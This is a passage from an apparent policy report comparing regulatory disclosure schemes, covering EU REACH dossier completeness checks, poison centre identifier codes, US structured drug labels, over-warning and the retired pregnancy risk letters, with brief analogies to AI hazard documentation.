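The 58 per cent figure is harsh in one respect, because a single deficient endpoint made a dossier non-compliant, and most of the non-compliant dossiers had only one or two. Springer and colleagues call this approach very conservative, but defend it because the endpoints matter for health and the environment and companies sell hundreds of thousands of tonnes of some of these substances a year.

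The unsettled 42 per cent should not be counted as failures or passes. The team examined a small selection of these cases more closely and decided many of them, some as passes and others as failures. Companies that failed had usually given a weak justification for a waiver. For example, companies left out a two-generation study of effects on reproduction because the substance had shown low toxicity in other tests. That argument can be acceptable if the company also addresses exposure, but most did not. The closer examination excluded cases that relied entirely on read-across, so it does not show how the whole group would have fared.

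The screening was also quicker and simpler than ECHA's evaluation. The team could compare its health results with ECHA's decisions for 31 dossiers, and the two largely agreed.

One of the two most common faults across the endpoints was that the laboratory had tested a material that did not match the registered substance, and the company had not justified the difference. The format of the time made this easy to overlook. According to *Updated completeness check* (Sanchez Saez, 2015), an ECHA presentation to companies, IUCLID 5 had a yes/no box for whether the test material was the same as the registered substance, plus free text on its identity. In IUCLID 6, which came out in 2016, ECHA removed the box and made companies describe the material's composition in a structured, reusable record. Software can compare two compositions much more easily than it can check whether a "yes" is correct.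 The German screening came too early to measure whether the change reduced the number of mismatches.

### Why ECHA added checks by staff

ECHA's original completeness check, dating from 2008, was entirely automatic. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020), a report for the German Environment Agency, found that a dossier could pass as long as each required field contained some letters or numbers. It quotes the environmental law group ClientEarth, which pointed out that random keystrokes would have counted as a valid entry. Companies could also download the checking tool and run it before submitting, which helped honest companies find their mistakes but also let dishonest ones keep adding characters until the dossier passed.

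In July 2013 a Bulgarian company, Nikimol, registered charcoal separately from the companies that had already registered it as a group, and ECHA issued a registration number three days later. REACheck Solutions, the group's lead registrant, appealed, saying that the group's dossier contained studies while Nikimol's lacked even basic physical and toxicological data. Nikimol denied this.

According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016), the agency at first defended the registration, but conceded at the hearing that the dossier did not meet the information requirements. It still argued that at this stage it had to check only that the required elements were present, not judge their quality. REACheck had complained of nine separate charcoal submissions in March 2013, and by the hearing in October 2015 there were 111.

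ECHA also accepted that Nikimol had benefited from a flaw in how the software handled studies labelled "disregarded study". In March 2016 the Board ruled that the software's limits did not release ECHA from its legal duty to check that dossiers were complete.

ECHA staff began checking dossiers three months after the ruling, but the agency had planned the checks before it. In November 2015 Sanchez Saez told companies that staff checks would start in mid-2016, to stop dossiers with "manifestly irrelevant data" in place of the required information. The European Parliament's environment committee had written to ECHA about the problem in 2012, and members of the agency's own management board had raised it repeatedly. Führ and colleagues present the checks as a response to the ruling, but it came too late to be the cause. The charcoal appeal may have added to the pressure, since it had been pending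 since 2013.

#### What the staff look for

If a dossier has certain features, such as a waiver, the system stops it so that staff can read the relevant parts. Staff are often looking for problems that a person notices at once. For example, ECHA will not accept "not available" as a substance name, or a text template submitted without the details filled in. The Validation assistant doesn't display the staff checks, so a company can get a clean report from it and still fail.

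Mägi gives an example of a waiver that would fail and one that would pass. If a company omits the test for self-ignition because, in its experience, the substance does not ignite, the waiver is incomplete. The company can instead state that the substance is a liquid with a flash point above 200 °C, for which REACH does not require the test. The first reason may well be true, but it gives the reader nothing to verify, unlike a specific claim under a legal exemption.

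*Enhanced completeness check delivers its first results*, an article in the trade publication Teknoscienze, reports that staff had verified 1,653 dossiers, a third of those submitted. They sent back 329 of them, or 20 per cent, most often because of problems with the substance's identity (180 dossiers) or the justification for a waiver (136). Of the companies that had to improve their dossiers, 95 per cent passed on the second attempt, and the rest missed the deadline or failed again.

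Companies did no better in 2017, the first full year. Staff verified 4,752 dossiers and sent back 25 per cent, according to ECHA figures that Führ and colleagues reproduce. Again, 95 per cent of those sent back passed on the second attempt.

It is hard to know how much the dossiers improved between the two attempts. Some companies presumably had the missing information but had put it in the wrong place or forgotten to enter it. Others may only have learned what wording would pass, since ECHA lists the failures in its letter and publishes examples of acceptable wording. ECHA says its staff do not assess the quality of the information at this stage, so a company could pass by giving a reason for a waiver that is specific and relevant but false.

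Staff checks can also be less predictable than software. One company said it had submitted two similar dossiers with the same waiver within a few weeks, and that ECHA had accepted one and rejected the other. Consultants working for ECHA concluded from this that the checks were inconsistent. Führ and colleagues object that one anecdote is weak evidence for a general finding. They would rather have staff go back and check the same fields in a company's other dossiers whenever they find a fault in one.

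Since March 2021, ECHA staff have also checked the chemical safety report, which must contain an exposure scenario for each use of the substance that the company lists in IUCLID. The company must give a quantitative estimate of workers' exposure, and a general statement that the exposure is negligible is not enough.

These changes did not automatically fix the older dossiers. The first two registration deadlines covered the chemicals with the highest tonnages and some of the most hazardous ones, and those dossiers went through the original check. ECHA has gone back to some of them and given the companies a chance to add missing information, but by 2020 it had revoked only a few registrations. A disclosure scheme that starts with a weak check can therefore leave poor documents in circulation for years after the authority fixes the check.

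### Evaluating the content

ECHA uses a separate process, called the compliance check, to judge whether the science in a dossier is good enough. Its specialists read the studies, assess the arguments for read-across and waivers, and can order a company to supply new data. They check only the dossiers they select, and only after the company has its registration number. REACH originally required the agency to check 5 per cent of dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020, with deadlines at the end of 2023 for substances of 100 tonnes or more and the end of 2027 for the rest.

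Führ and colleagues cite estimates that one full-time staff member can complete five compliance checks a year, and that a check takes 461 days on average. By comparison, the automatic check let the charcoal dossier through in three days.

ECHA found at least one failure in about three quarters of the dossiers it evaluated in 2018 and 2019, all of which had passed some kind of completeness check. The agency concentrates on substances that might be dangerous and on dossiers with suspected gaps, so this proportion may not hold for all registrations.

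By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23 per cent of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. For substances of 100 tonnes or more, the share was 34 per cent.

ECHA published newer figures in 2026. In 2025 it carried out 190 full compliance checks covering 274 substances and adopted 208 decisions, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. It also examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to submit their own data, and found almost all of them non-compliant. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* summarises the agency's review of the past five years, during which it evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and made 1,198 decisions. In those decisions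 ECHA demanded 6,693 additional pieces of information, or between five and six per decision on average.

Since 2019 ECHA has addressed each decision to all the companies whose dossiers on the substance are non-compliant, so one decision can cover many dossiers. In 2024, for instance, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations. The 12 per cent obtained by dividing 1,198 by 10,000 may therefore understate the share of dossiers that failed.

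### Poison centre notifications

A second EU scheme relies much more on a shared identifier. When a child drinks drain cleaner, a parent or doctor may call a poison centre, which needs to know what the product contains. Companies that place mixtures with health or physical hazards on the EU market must therefore send the authorities each product's composition, toxicity and labelling in a harmonised electronic format.

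The Unique Formula Identifier (UFI) connects the bottle to this notification. The company prints the code on the label and enters it in the notification. If the code appears in the safety data sheet, it belongs in section 1. For products with only industrial uses, the company can put the code in the sheet instead of on the label. A caller reads out the code, and the poison centre uses it to find the recipe.

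Companies generate the code themselves with an ECHA tool. They enter their VAT number and a number they choose for the recipe, and the tool converts the two into sixteen letters and digits in four blocks. One of the sixteen is a check character, which the tool calculates from the other fifteen. If a character is misprinted, the check character should no longer match the rest, so anyone with a validator can detect the error without knowing anything about the product.

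A valid code is thus very unlikely to contain a misprint. But the check character can't reveal whether the company generated the code without ever sending a notification, or changed the recipe afterwards and kept the old code.

#### The 2025 inspections

Inspectors from 18 countries examined 1,597 mixtures between January and June 2025, most of them consumer products. They tested the codes with the validator on ECHA's website and compared notifications with labels and safety data sheets. The table gives the main results from ECHA's *Enforcement of the notifications to the Poison Centres* (2026). The number of mixtures varies by row because not every requirement applied to every product.

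| What inspectors checked | Mixtures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code on the label | 1,230 | 98% correct |
| Match between the codes on the label and in the notification | 1,105 | 99.5% identical |
| Code on the label, where mandatory | 1,203 | 15% missing |
| Notification, where mandatory | 1,432 | 19% missing |
| Agreement between notification and label | 1,272 | 13% inconsistent |
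| Agreement between notification and safety data sheet | 1,272 | 17% inconsistent |

Companies that used a code nearly always used it correctly. They did much worse at sending the notification that makes the code useful, and at keeping the three documents consistent. For about one product in eight, the information accompanying the code differed between the label and the notification, although the codes themselves almost always matched.

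Of the 159 products whose label and notification disagreed, 76 per cent had a discrepancy in the hazard symbols, warnings or other labelling elements, and 29 per cent in the volume of the container. A wrong volume will rarely matter to a doctor. The disagreements with the safety data sheet are more worrying, because 63 per cent of them concerned the ingredients and 33 per cent the toxicity information. The overall rate of 17 per cent is slightly too low because ECHA included products that did not need a sheet. Among products that did, the rate was about 19 per cent.

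ECHA suggests that companies may keep composition and hazard data in different systems and do not always update them at the same time. A shared code lets a reader find both documents but does not keep them consistent. Shared numbers for AI hazards, such as those Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose, would presumably have the same limitation. Every card in a supply chain could give the correct number even if one developer described the hazard as fixed and another described it as open.

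Inspectors found less evidence of companies using one code for different recipes. In 155 cases, the company said it had used the same code in other notifications. The composition was identical in 122 of these and different in two. Inspectors could not tell whether it matched in the other 31, possibly because another company had made the other notification and they had no access to it.

#### What the figures can support

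As in the safety data sheet inspections, each country chose its own products, so these percentages do not describe the European market. Some inspectors targeted likely offenders based on risk or earlier checks, some worked with customs, and others took products from shop shelves or chose at random. Germany contributed 474 mixtures and Malta six. If inspectors mostly chose suspicious products, the true share of missing notifications could be well below 19 per cent.

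The contrast between the codes and the rest of the information is more reliable, because inspectors found both in the same set of products. A biased selection could have exaggerated the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why the code's structure was correct 98 per cent of the time while so many notifications were missing. The narrow lesson is that an automatic check improves confidence in what it checks. The German screening, which used a different kind of selection and applied the same questions to nearly two thousand high-volume dossiers, supports the same conclusion.

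Some of the 15 per cent that lacked a code on the label may have been products that their sellers reasonably thought were legal. When the inspections started, the authorities believed that shops could still sell some older stock without a code. In June 2025, near the end of the project, ECHA changed its interpretation and decided that every hazardous mixture on sale had needed one since January.

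Software could in principle make many of these comparisons, because the notifications are already machine-readable, but the inspectors often struggled to get access to them. EU law restricts the use of notifications mainly to emergency health response, and national bodies disagree about whether they may share the data with enforcement authorities. Inspectors were in contact with a poison centre or the responsible national body for only 43 per cent of the mixtures. ECHA's enforcement forum has asked the European Commission to give inspectors more direct access.

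## US drug labels: structured data around regulated prose

Unlike the EU's poison centre notifications, US drug labels are public, and anyone can download them in a machine-readable format. In US drug regulation, "label" usually means the prescribing information rather than the sticker on the bottle. This is a long document for doctors and pharmacists that covers what a drug is for, how to give it and what harm it can do.

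The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reformed drug labels twice within about a year. One reform introduced a file format that software could read, and the other rearranged the text for human readers. The file format turned facts about the product into data but left nearly all of the safety information as prose.

### A new layout and a new file format

The new layout came from FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (January 2006), a rule that reordered the sections, set minimum standards for their appearance and required a table of contents. Older labels opened with the drug's chemistry and pharmacology, while the new ones begin with what the drug is for and how to give it, and cover the chemistry much later.

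The rule also added Highlights, a half-page summary at the top of the label. According to MDedge, a medical news publisher, Highlights shows when the FDA first approved the drug, lists recent major changes and refers readers to the full sections. The rule covered new and recently approved drugs. American Medical News (2006) reported that most older drugs could keep the old layout. A generic drug has to switch only when its brand-name equivalent does.

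The file format, Structured Product Labeling (SPL), comes from Health Level Seven, a standards body for health data. It uses XML, a text format in which tags identify each piece of content. The FDA's drug centre stopped accepting labels as PDFs on October 31, 2005, according to FDA guidance, and its centre for vaccines and other biological products followed in October 2008. A company could convert an old label to SPL without changing any of the wording doctors read.

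### What is coded on a real label

The label for Lipitor, Pfizer's brand of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, shows how SPL divides the information.

| Part of the label | Entry for the 10 mg tablet | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | Atorvastatin calcium | Code from a list of substances |
| Strength | 10 mg | Number and unit |
| Product code | 0071-0155 | Identifier for the company and product |
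| Dosage form and colour | Film-coated tablet, white | Controlled vocabulary |
| Section type | Adverse reactions (34084-4) | Code for the heading |
| Side effects | Muscle pain and many others | Prose and tables |
| Interactions | Digoxin (a heart drug) and others | Prose and tables |
| Warnings | Muscle damage, liver problems | Prose |

FDA's *Structured Product Labeling Resources* lists permitted values for details as fine as a tablet's shape and flavour, but no field records that Lipitor can cause muscle pain. Software can find the adverse reactions section by its code, and then has to interpret the text to identify the reactions.

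Drug regulators and companies together developed a controlled vocabulary for side effects, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). It groups different wordings of the same problem under a preferred term. For example, "acute liver failure" comes under "acute hepatic failure". But the FDA does not require companies to use MedDRA terms in labels, so people who want coded side effects have to add the codes themselves.

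In *An Interactive User Interface for Drug Labeling to Improve Readability and Decision-Making*, Abedtash and Duke used software that searched each label for MedDRA terms and tagged every match, such as "myalgia" (muscle pain) in the Lipitor label. The FDA does something similar in FDALabel, its public search tool, but warns that a match may refer to the disease the drug treats, or to another illness patients had, rather than a side effect. For *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions*, people marked up the text by hand and matched each reaction to MedDRA.

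Labels also state a drug's approved uses in prose. Fung, Jao and Demner-Fushman used software to extract these uses from 6,797 labels. The software found 95 per cent of the uses, but 23 per cent of what it extracted was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable to a researcher who plans to check the results, but it is risky for a program that advises doctors.

The section codes are still useful because where a side effect appears on the label is a clue to its importance. Liver failure in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, means something different from liver failure in a long list of reactions that patients have reported. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* used this distinction to pick out the most serious reactions, which would be much harder with a PDF.

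### From the manufacturer to the public database

A company with a new brand-name drug negotiates the wording of the label with the FDA, which has to approve it. The company then submits the text and coded product data in a Structured Product Labeling (SPL) file. Software checks the file, and the label later appears in two public databases, FDALabel and the National Library of Medicine's DailyMed. FDALabel had 59,274 labels for human prescription drugs and biological products in June 2026.

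FDA's *Structured Product Labeling (SPL) Implementation Guide with Validation Procedures* (2023) describes tests for everything from the file's header to the imprint on a tablet. FDA also publishes the lists that software uses for these tests, including one of permitted dosage forms and one that matches each active ingredient to its active moiety, the part of the molecule that produces the effect. Checks against these lists can catch an invented dosage form or an ingredient matched with the wrong moiety, but they can't show whether a paragraph about liver damage is up to date or whether the company copied every row of a table of side effects.

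Although the FDA approves drug labels, it warns that it has not verified the contents of the public SPL files, including the coded entries, and that they may differ from the latest approved text. Marketing dates, for example, are not always accurate. Some differences from the approved text are legitimate, because a company may add or strengthen a warning while the FDA is still reviewing the change, which makes the public file more current than the approved label.

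Mamirov and colleagues propose that AI developers publish JSON fields alongside a PDF. This could create a similar gap, although this is an inference. A reviewer might read the PDF carefully while buyers' software used the JSON, and nobody would notice that the two disagreed.

### Differences between labels that should match

Generic drugs offer an unusually good test of label consistency because a generic's label must match the brand's, with a few exceptions such as patent-protected text. In *Generic Drugs*, FDA tells manufacturers to review the brand's label routinely and to update their own promptly when it changes. An auditor can therefore find errors by comparing labels, without knowing which side effects a drug causes.

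Jon Duke of the Regenstrief Institute and his colleagues made this comparison for 9,105 labels, using software to count the side effects on each, in a study that Indiana University School of Medicine (2012) announced. Of the drugs with more than one manufacturer, 68 per cent had discrepancies between their labels, and 78 per cent of generic manufacturers had produced labels that differed from the brand's.

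Most of the differences were small. The median gap between the longest and shortest list for the same drug was two side effects, but a minority of drugs had very large gaps, which raised the mean to twelve. The team read the labels of the 25 drugs with the greatest discrepancies and found missing tables, outdated reports of side effects and formatting problems. Some of the formatting problems may have caused software errors without misleading a human reader. However, comparing counts misses cases where two labels list the same number of side effects but not the same ones.

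Validation can fail to catch a missing table. The section still has the right code and contains text, so software that doesn't compare it with the brand's label won't detect the omission.

Labels change often enough that copies quickly go out of date. *Description and Validation of a Novel AI Tool, LabelComp, for the Identification*, which describes a tool for finding changes in the side effects listed on labels, covers 87 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2021 and 2022. Of the 60 that had been approved for more than a year, 37 already had at least one updated label. The reviewers compared PDFs of the approved labels, even though the FDA had long since stopped accepting labels from companies as PDFs.

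Duke suggested that manufacturers stop copying the list of side effects. A central organisation would instead maintain one list for each drug, and every label for that drug would refer to it. This would remove the differences between manufacturers' side effect lists, but a mistake in the central list would affect every label.

More recent audits have also found labels that are too vague to classify. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* checked the labels of 50 drugs in February 2026, four-fifths of them from the FDA. Twelve mentioned a blocked intestine or a closely related condition, 28 did not, and ten used unclear wording such as "severe constipation". People had reported 28 drugs unusually often in connection with blocked intestines, and eleven of those had labels that didn't specifically mention the problem. Such reports can't prove that a drug is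 responsible, so these are not necessarily omissions. But the ten unclear labels show that when companies can choose their own terms, readers can't always tell whether a label covers a particular side effect.

Regulators also disagree about which risks deserve the most prominence. For cancer drugs and supportive medicines, China, Japan and the United States agreed on whether to have a boxed warning in only 36 per cent of cases, according to *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines in China*. The countries have different rules, so the disagreement doesn't mean any label broke its own country's rules.

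### Over-warning

Labels can also list too many side effects. In 2006 the FDA issued guidance against listing every reported side effect, however rare or minor. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) tested whether the guidance had worked. As Psychiatric News reported, they downloaded every drug label on DailyMed on December 17, 2009, and used software to extract the side effects from 5,602 of them. The software had been 94 per cent accurate in an earlier test.

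The median label listed 49 different side effects, and the mean was 69.8. The longest list had 525, and 588 labels listed more than 150. Labels listed more side effects for newer drugs than for older ones, and more for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs than for the rest. They listed the most for drugs that treat psychiatric, neurological and rheumatic conditions.

Duke and his colleagues concluded that the guidance did not appear to have reduced over-warning. But they examined labels less than four years after the guidance, and many older drugs did not have to adopt the new layout. Their study is good evidence that the lists were long in 2009, but weaker evidence that such guidance can't shorten them.

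#### Why companies list so much

Liability gives companies a reason to add side effects to their labels and little reason to remove them. If a brand-name manufacturer fails to warn of a harm promptly, injured patients can sue, which AJMC's *FDA's Generic-Drug Label Rule Draws Controversy* (2014) describes as a strong incentive to act quickly. Adding a line to the list costs almost nothing by comparison, and a company is unlikely to be sued because its label is too long.

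Companies had worried that patients would sue over drugs with old-format labels, arguing that these warned less clearly than the new ones. The FDA tried to limit such suits by stating in the preamble to the 2006 rule that its approval of a label overrides conflicting state requirements, as Pharmaceutical Executive reported. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which let a patient sue a brand-name manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the label. In 2011 the Court largely protected generic manufacturers from such claims because they have to copy the brand's label.

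The evidence fits the liability explanation but doesn't prove it. A popular drug exposes its maker to more potential lawsuits, but it also produces more reports of side effects because more people take it. Either could explain why the most commonly dispensed drugs had longer lists.

AI developers might respond the same way if courts made them liable for failing to warn of known risks, although this is an inference. A completeness score that rose with every risk a developer mentioned would add to the incentive.

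#### The case for long lists

The drug industry's main trade association said that companies were following FDA requirements to disclose risks even without clear proof that the drug caused them. The FDA replied that long lists of rare and minor events are not useful when no data support a causal link. *Side Effects?* (2011), a news article reposted on a blog, quotes both.

The industry's argument is reasonable when the harm is serious. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, FDA rules require a new warning as soon as plausible evidence links a drug to a significant risk, even without proof. If a drug might cause liver failure, patients could die while companies waited for proof. The argument is much weaker for a few reports of hiccups. Duke wanted the FDA to define "minor" effects formally so that companies would know what they could safely leave out.

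Long lists can also help a doctor who has a specific question. If a patient on a new drug develops an unusual rash, the doctor may want to know whether anyone else has reported one, and a list of the ten most common side effects probably won't help. Abedtash and Duke argue that doctors usually consult labels to find one fact about one patient. A long list is less of a burden if the doctor can search it.

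But the lists often leave out what the doctor needs to judge the answer. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource to accelerate drug safety* points out that a label may mention that patients have reported an effect since the drug went on sale without giving the number of cases or the rate. An effect reported once can therefore look the same as one reported a thousand times. Clinical trial registries, by contrast, have fields for how many participants had each adverse event.

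Length can also make a label seem more complete than it is. Sullivan, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Physicians' use of and preferences for FDA-approved prescribing information*, interviewed 70 physicians about invented labels. The interviews suggested that physicians could mistake a long list of examples of interacting drugs for a comprehensive one, and might then assume that a drug missing from it was safe to combine.

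Patients see some of the same information in the leaflets that come with their medicines. Health workers told the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, that these leaflets list too many side effects and frighten some patients into stopping treatment without asking anyone. Because this evidence comes from small group discussions, the foundation's *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025) can't show how often this happens.

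### Who gained from the reforms

SPL has most clearly benefited researchers. The SIDER project used the files to build a public database linking 888 drugs to 1,450 side effect terms, and at least two other teams built similar resources, according to *Profiling structured product labeling with NDF-RT and RxNorm*. Duke's two studies would also have taken far more work without thousands of labels in one format.

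The most direct test of whether SPL could help patients took place at the Regenstrief Institute. *Value of New Drug Labeling Knowledge for e-Prescribing* (2008), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the work, describes an early audit of the SPL files. The files covered 23 per cent of the drugs in RxNorm, a standard US list of drug names, but 77 per cent of the prescriptions that community pharmacies had filled. Companies had evidently supplied files for many of the most commonly used drugs.

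The researchers then searched 30 years of records from more than 50,000 patients for cases in which a patient had received or been prescribed a drug despite a recorded intolerance to it. A method based on SPL found four times as many of these cases as the institute's existing system, and twice as many patients with at least one.

The extra alerts weren't due to SPL alone, because the new method also used other public drug vocabularies to work out which drugs were related. Some of those alerts may not have been useful. According to the study, this kind of software tends to raise false alarms, and doctors who see too many may start to ignore the real ones. Because the study used old records, it could not show whether the alerts would have prevented harm.

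The team built a prescribing program around the public data, but good data was not enough to get it installed as planned. At one site, doctors already kept allergies and medical problems in a proprietary system that could not exchange data with the new program, so they might have had to enter that information twice. Both test sites were also installing other software.

#### Whether Highlights helped prescribers

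There is less evidence on Highlights. In one online study, researchers showed 500 primary care physicians a new-layout label for an invented painkiller that also prevented heart attacks. Most of the physicians went through the sections in order and concentrated on practical ones, such as dosage and warnings. About a fifth opened no section after the contents page. When the researchers asked them to focus on how well the drug worked, 12 per cent went straight to the clinical studies.

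The results suggest that many physicians can find what they want in the new layout. But the study didn't test the old layout, so it can't show that the reform made physicians faster or improved their decisions. The physicians who skipped every section may have been trying to finish the survey, and might behave differently with a real patient.

A more basic limitation of Highlights is that everyone gets the same summary. It covers the most severe or frequent problems in the whole population, but a doctor may be treating a 71-year-old woman who takes four other drugs. For such a patient, Abedtash and Duke built a program that hides the sections on pregnancy and children and marks mentions of her illnesses and medicines in the rest of the text. They did not measure whether it helped doctors.

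Many prescribers may never see Highlights. The ten health workers in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's focus groups generally got drug information from services such as Drugs.com rather than directly from the FDA. These services often draw on FDA information, so better labels could still help prescribers who never open one.

The EU is at an earlier stage. Its medicines agency, national regulators and the European Commission have agreed to develop a common standard for electronic product information, based on FHIR, a newer format from the organisation that developed SPL. *Standards in sync* reports that several groups were still working on the technical guide in mid-2025, with an initial goal of covering 80 per cent of medicines.

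## Pregnancy risk letters: a field that was withdrawn

Nearly all the safety information on a US drug label is prose, but in 1979 FDA began requiring companies to sum up a drug's risk in pregnancy with one of five letters: A, B, C, D or X. Doctors came to rely heavily on the letters. FDA abolished them in a rule that took effect in June 2015 because it had concluded that doctors often misread them.

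### What each letter meant

The definitions appear in FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), the agency's proposal to drop the letters. "Adequate" here is short for "adequate and well-controlled."

| Letter | Evidence | Benefit against risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adequate studies in pregnant women found no risk to the fetus | Not part of the definition |
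| B | Animal studies found no harm, and there are no adequate human studies; *or* animal studies found harm, but adequate human studies did not | Not part of the definition |
| C | Animal studies found harm, and there are no adequate human studies | Benefits may be acceptable despite the risks |
| C | There are no animal studies and no adequate human studies | Not part of the definition |
| D | There is evidence of risk to human fetuses | Benefits may be acceptable despite the risks |
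| X | Studies in animals or humans, or reports from use, show harm to the fetus | The risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |

The letters therefore depended on the kind of evidence available and, for some drugs, on a judgement of benefit against risk. They also seemed to indicate the size of the risk, although no category was defined by it. A drug that harmed one fetus in ten and one that harmed one in ten thousand could both be in category D.

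Each letter came with sentences that the company had to print. For drugs in categories A and B, and for untested drugs in category C, these included advice to use the drug in pregnancy only if "clearly needed". Doctors therefore got the same advice about a drug with good human evidence of safety as about one that nobody had studied.

### Three drugs and two letters

Suppose that two imaginary drugs treat severe asthma and a third treats mild acne. Nobody has studied any of them in pregnant women.

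| | Asthma drug 1 | Asthma drug 2 | Acne drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Malformations in rats | None | Malformations in rats |
| Could the benefit justify the risk? | Yes | Nobody knows the risk | No |
| Letter | C | C | X |

The two asthma drugs share a letter, but only the first has animal findings a doctor can use. She can ask how the rats' dose compares with her patient's and weigh the answer against the danger of untreated asthma. The required text did distinguish the two drugs. For the first, the company had to describe the harm in animals and advise using the drug only if the potential benefit justified the potential risk. For the second, the company had to state that nobody had done animal reproduction studies.

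The acne drug has the same evidence as the first asthma drug but a much more alarming letter, because clearing up mild acne isn't worth the risk of a malformation. Someone who read the letters as a measure of toxicity would wrongly conclude that the acne drug was more toxic.

### How doctors read the letters

At a public hearing in 1997, participants told FDA that the letters misled readers into thinking that danger rose steadily from A to X and that drugs with the same letter were about equally risky. Both mistakes were easy to make because the letters are in alphabetical order and the two ends roughly match a scale of danger. Category A drugs had the best evidence of safety, and category X drugs were not to be used in pregnancy. But the categories in between, which held most drugs, did not follow that scale. Category C alone held more than 60 per cent of the products that had a letter.

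In 2009 a research firm working for the FDA interviewed 54 health care providers about how they prescribed for pregnant and breastfeeding women with chronic conditions. Many used almost nothing on the label except the pregnancy risk letter. They often looked the letter up in a secondary source, so they may never have seen the sentences that explained it.

The hearing and the interviews show why accurate text under the letter wasn't much of a safeguard, though not how often a misread letter led to a bad prescription.

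Participants at the hearing also wanted information that a letter could not give. About half of pregnancies are unplanned, so a woman may take a drug for weeks before she learns she is pregnant. She then needs to know what the exposure is likely to have done, and may be deciding whether to end the pregnancy. Labels dealt almost entirely with whether to prescribe the drug. Some participants complained that labels left out the risks of going without a medicine the mother needed.

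### The search for a better code

Before FDA replaced the letters with prose, a working group studied other countries' category systems, including Australia's, and then designed its own with letters, numbers and graphics. It wrote criteria for each level and applied them to animal and human findings for drugs whose risks were already known. None of the designs separated the drugs in a reliable and clinically informative way.

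In 2000 the agency also showed nurse-midwives and obstetricians six standard sentences, with phrases such as "does not appear to increase the risk" and "may increase the risk". The participants found much of the wording vague and thought some of the sentences overlapped. The 2008 proposal still contained a controlled vocabulary, which would often have required companies to rate the likelihood of increased risk as low, moderate or high. FDA removed those ratings from the final rule.

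That rule, FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), is usually called the Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule, or PLLR. FDA issued it in December 2014 and gave several reasons for dropping the letters:

- Clinicians used them as a grading system, which they were not.
- They did not separate findings in animals from findings in people, or rare and mild harms from common and severe ones.
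- They concentrated on structural birth defects and neglected other harms to the child's development.
- The right decision also depends on the patient, including how ill she is and what else she could take.

FDA added that it had never graded any other side effect with a letter or number.

Eleven public comments supported retiring the letters, while 16 favored keeping them or replacing them with another standard scheme. Many of the 16 supported using both the letter and the new text. Three called for keeping something like category X, but FDA replied that labels already have a section on which patients must not take the drug. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had asked for written sections instead of letters, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule (2014)*.

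One commenter wanted FDA to standardise the new information with codes so that databases and electronic health records could use it. FDA declined because the rule's main purpose was to inform prescribers. Software therefore has to interpret prose for pregnancy risks, as it does for side effects.

### Prose under fixed subheadings

The new pregnancy section has up to four parts. Namazy's *Physicians’ Perspective of the New PLLR* gives a sample section for an unnamed asthma drug, a self-injected antibody.

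| Subheading | When FDA requires it | Content in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy exposure registry | If there is a scientifically acceptable one | How to enrol in a study that follows women who took the drug |
| Risk summary | Always | Too few human data to judge the risk; no evidence of harm in monkeys at about 30 times the human exposure |
| Clinical considerations | If there is relevant information | Poorly controlled asthma raises the risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure) and premature birth |
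| Data | If the other parts rely on data | Doses, timing and results of the animal studies |

The risk summary also gives the background rates in the general population, which are 2 to 4 per cent for major birth defects and 15 to 20 per cent for miscarriage. Without these figures, a patient might blame the drug for a problem that can occur in any pregnancy.

Under the old definitions, this antibody would have been in category B. The data section discloses that the researchers did not examine the infant monkeys for internal or skeletal malformations, a limitation the letter would have hidden.

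The rule also requires companies to include the pregnancy section even if the body does not absorb the drug. FDA used to let them leave it out in that case, but readers could not tell whether the omission was deliberate. Companies must now explain in the section that the drug is not expected to reach the fetus. They must also state when there are no human data, or when the data don't show whether the drug is harmful.

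### New headings, few new data

FDA phased the rule in. Labels for drugs approved since June 2001 needed the full new format, while labels for most older drugs only had to drop the letter by June 2018. By November 2017 companies had converted more than 500 labels, and the agency expected about 1,500 more over the next three years, according to FDA's *Two Years of PLLR Implementation*.

*Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (Byrne, Saucedo and Spong, 2020) checked the labels of 290 new drugs that FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. All 152 drugs approved after the rule took effect had the new format. Of the 138 approved earlier, 45 missed the June 2019 deadline, and 26 still had the old format in January 2020.

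The content improved much less than the format. Only 31 of the 290 labels (11 per cent) had human data on pregnancy, while 90 per cent had animal data. Byrne and colleagues found no substantial increase in either after the rule. In FDA's own count of 1,795 new-format labels from 2015 to 2021, 811 (45 per cent) had some human pregnancy data, according to slides from Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *Margolis-FDA Workshop* (2023). Only 216 (12 per cent) gave any numbers. FDA probably found human data more often partly because its count was not limited to newly approved drugs, and researchers have had longer to study older ones.

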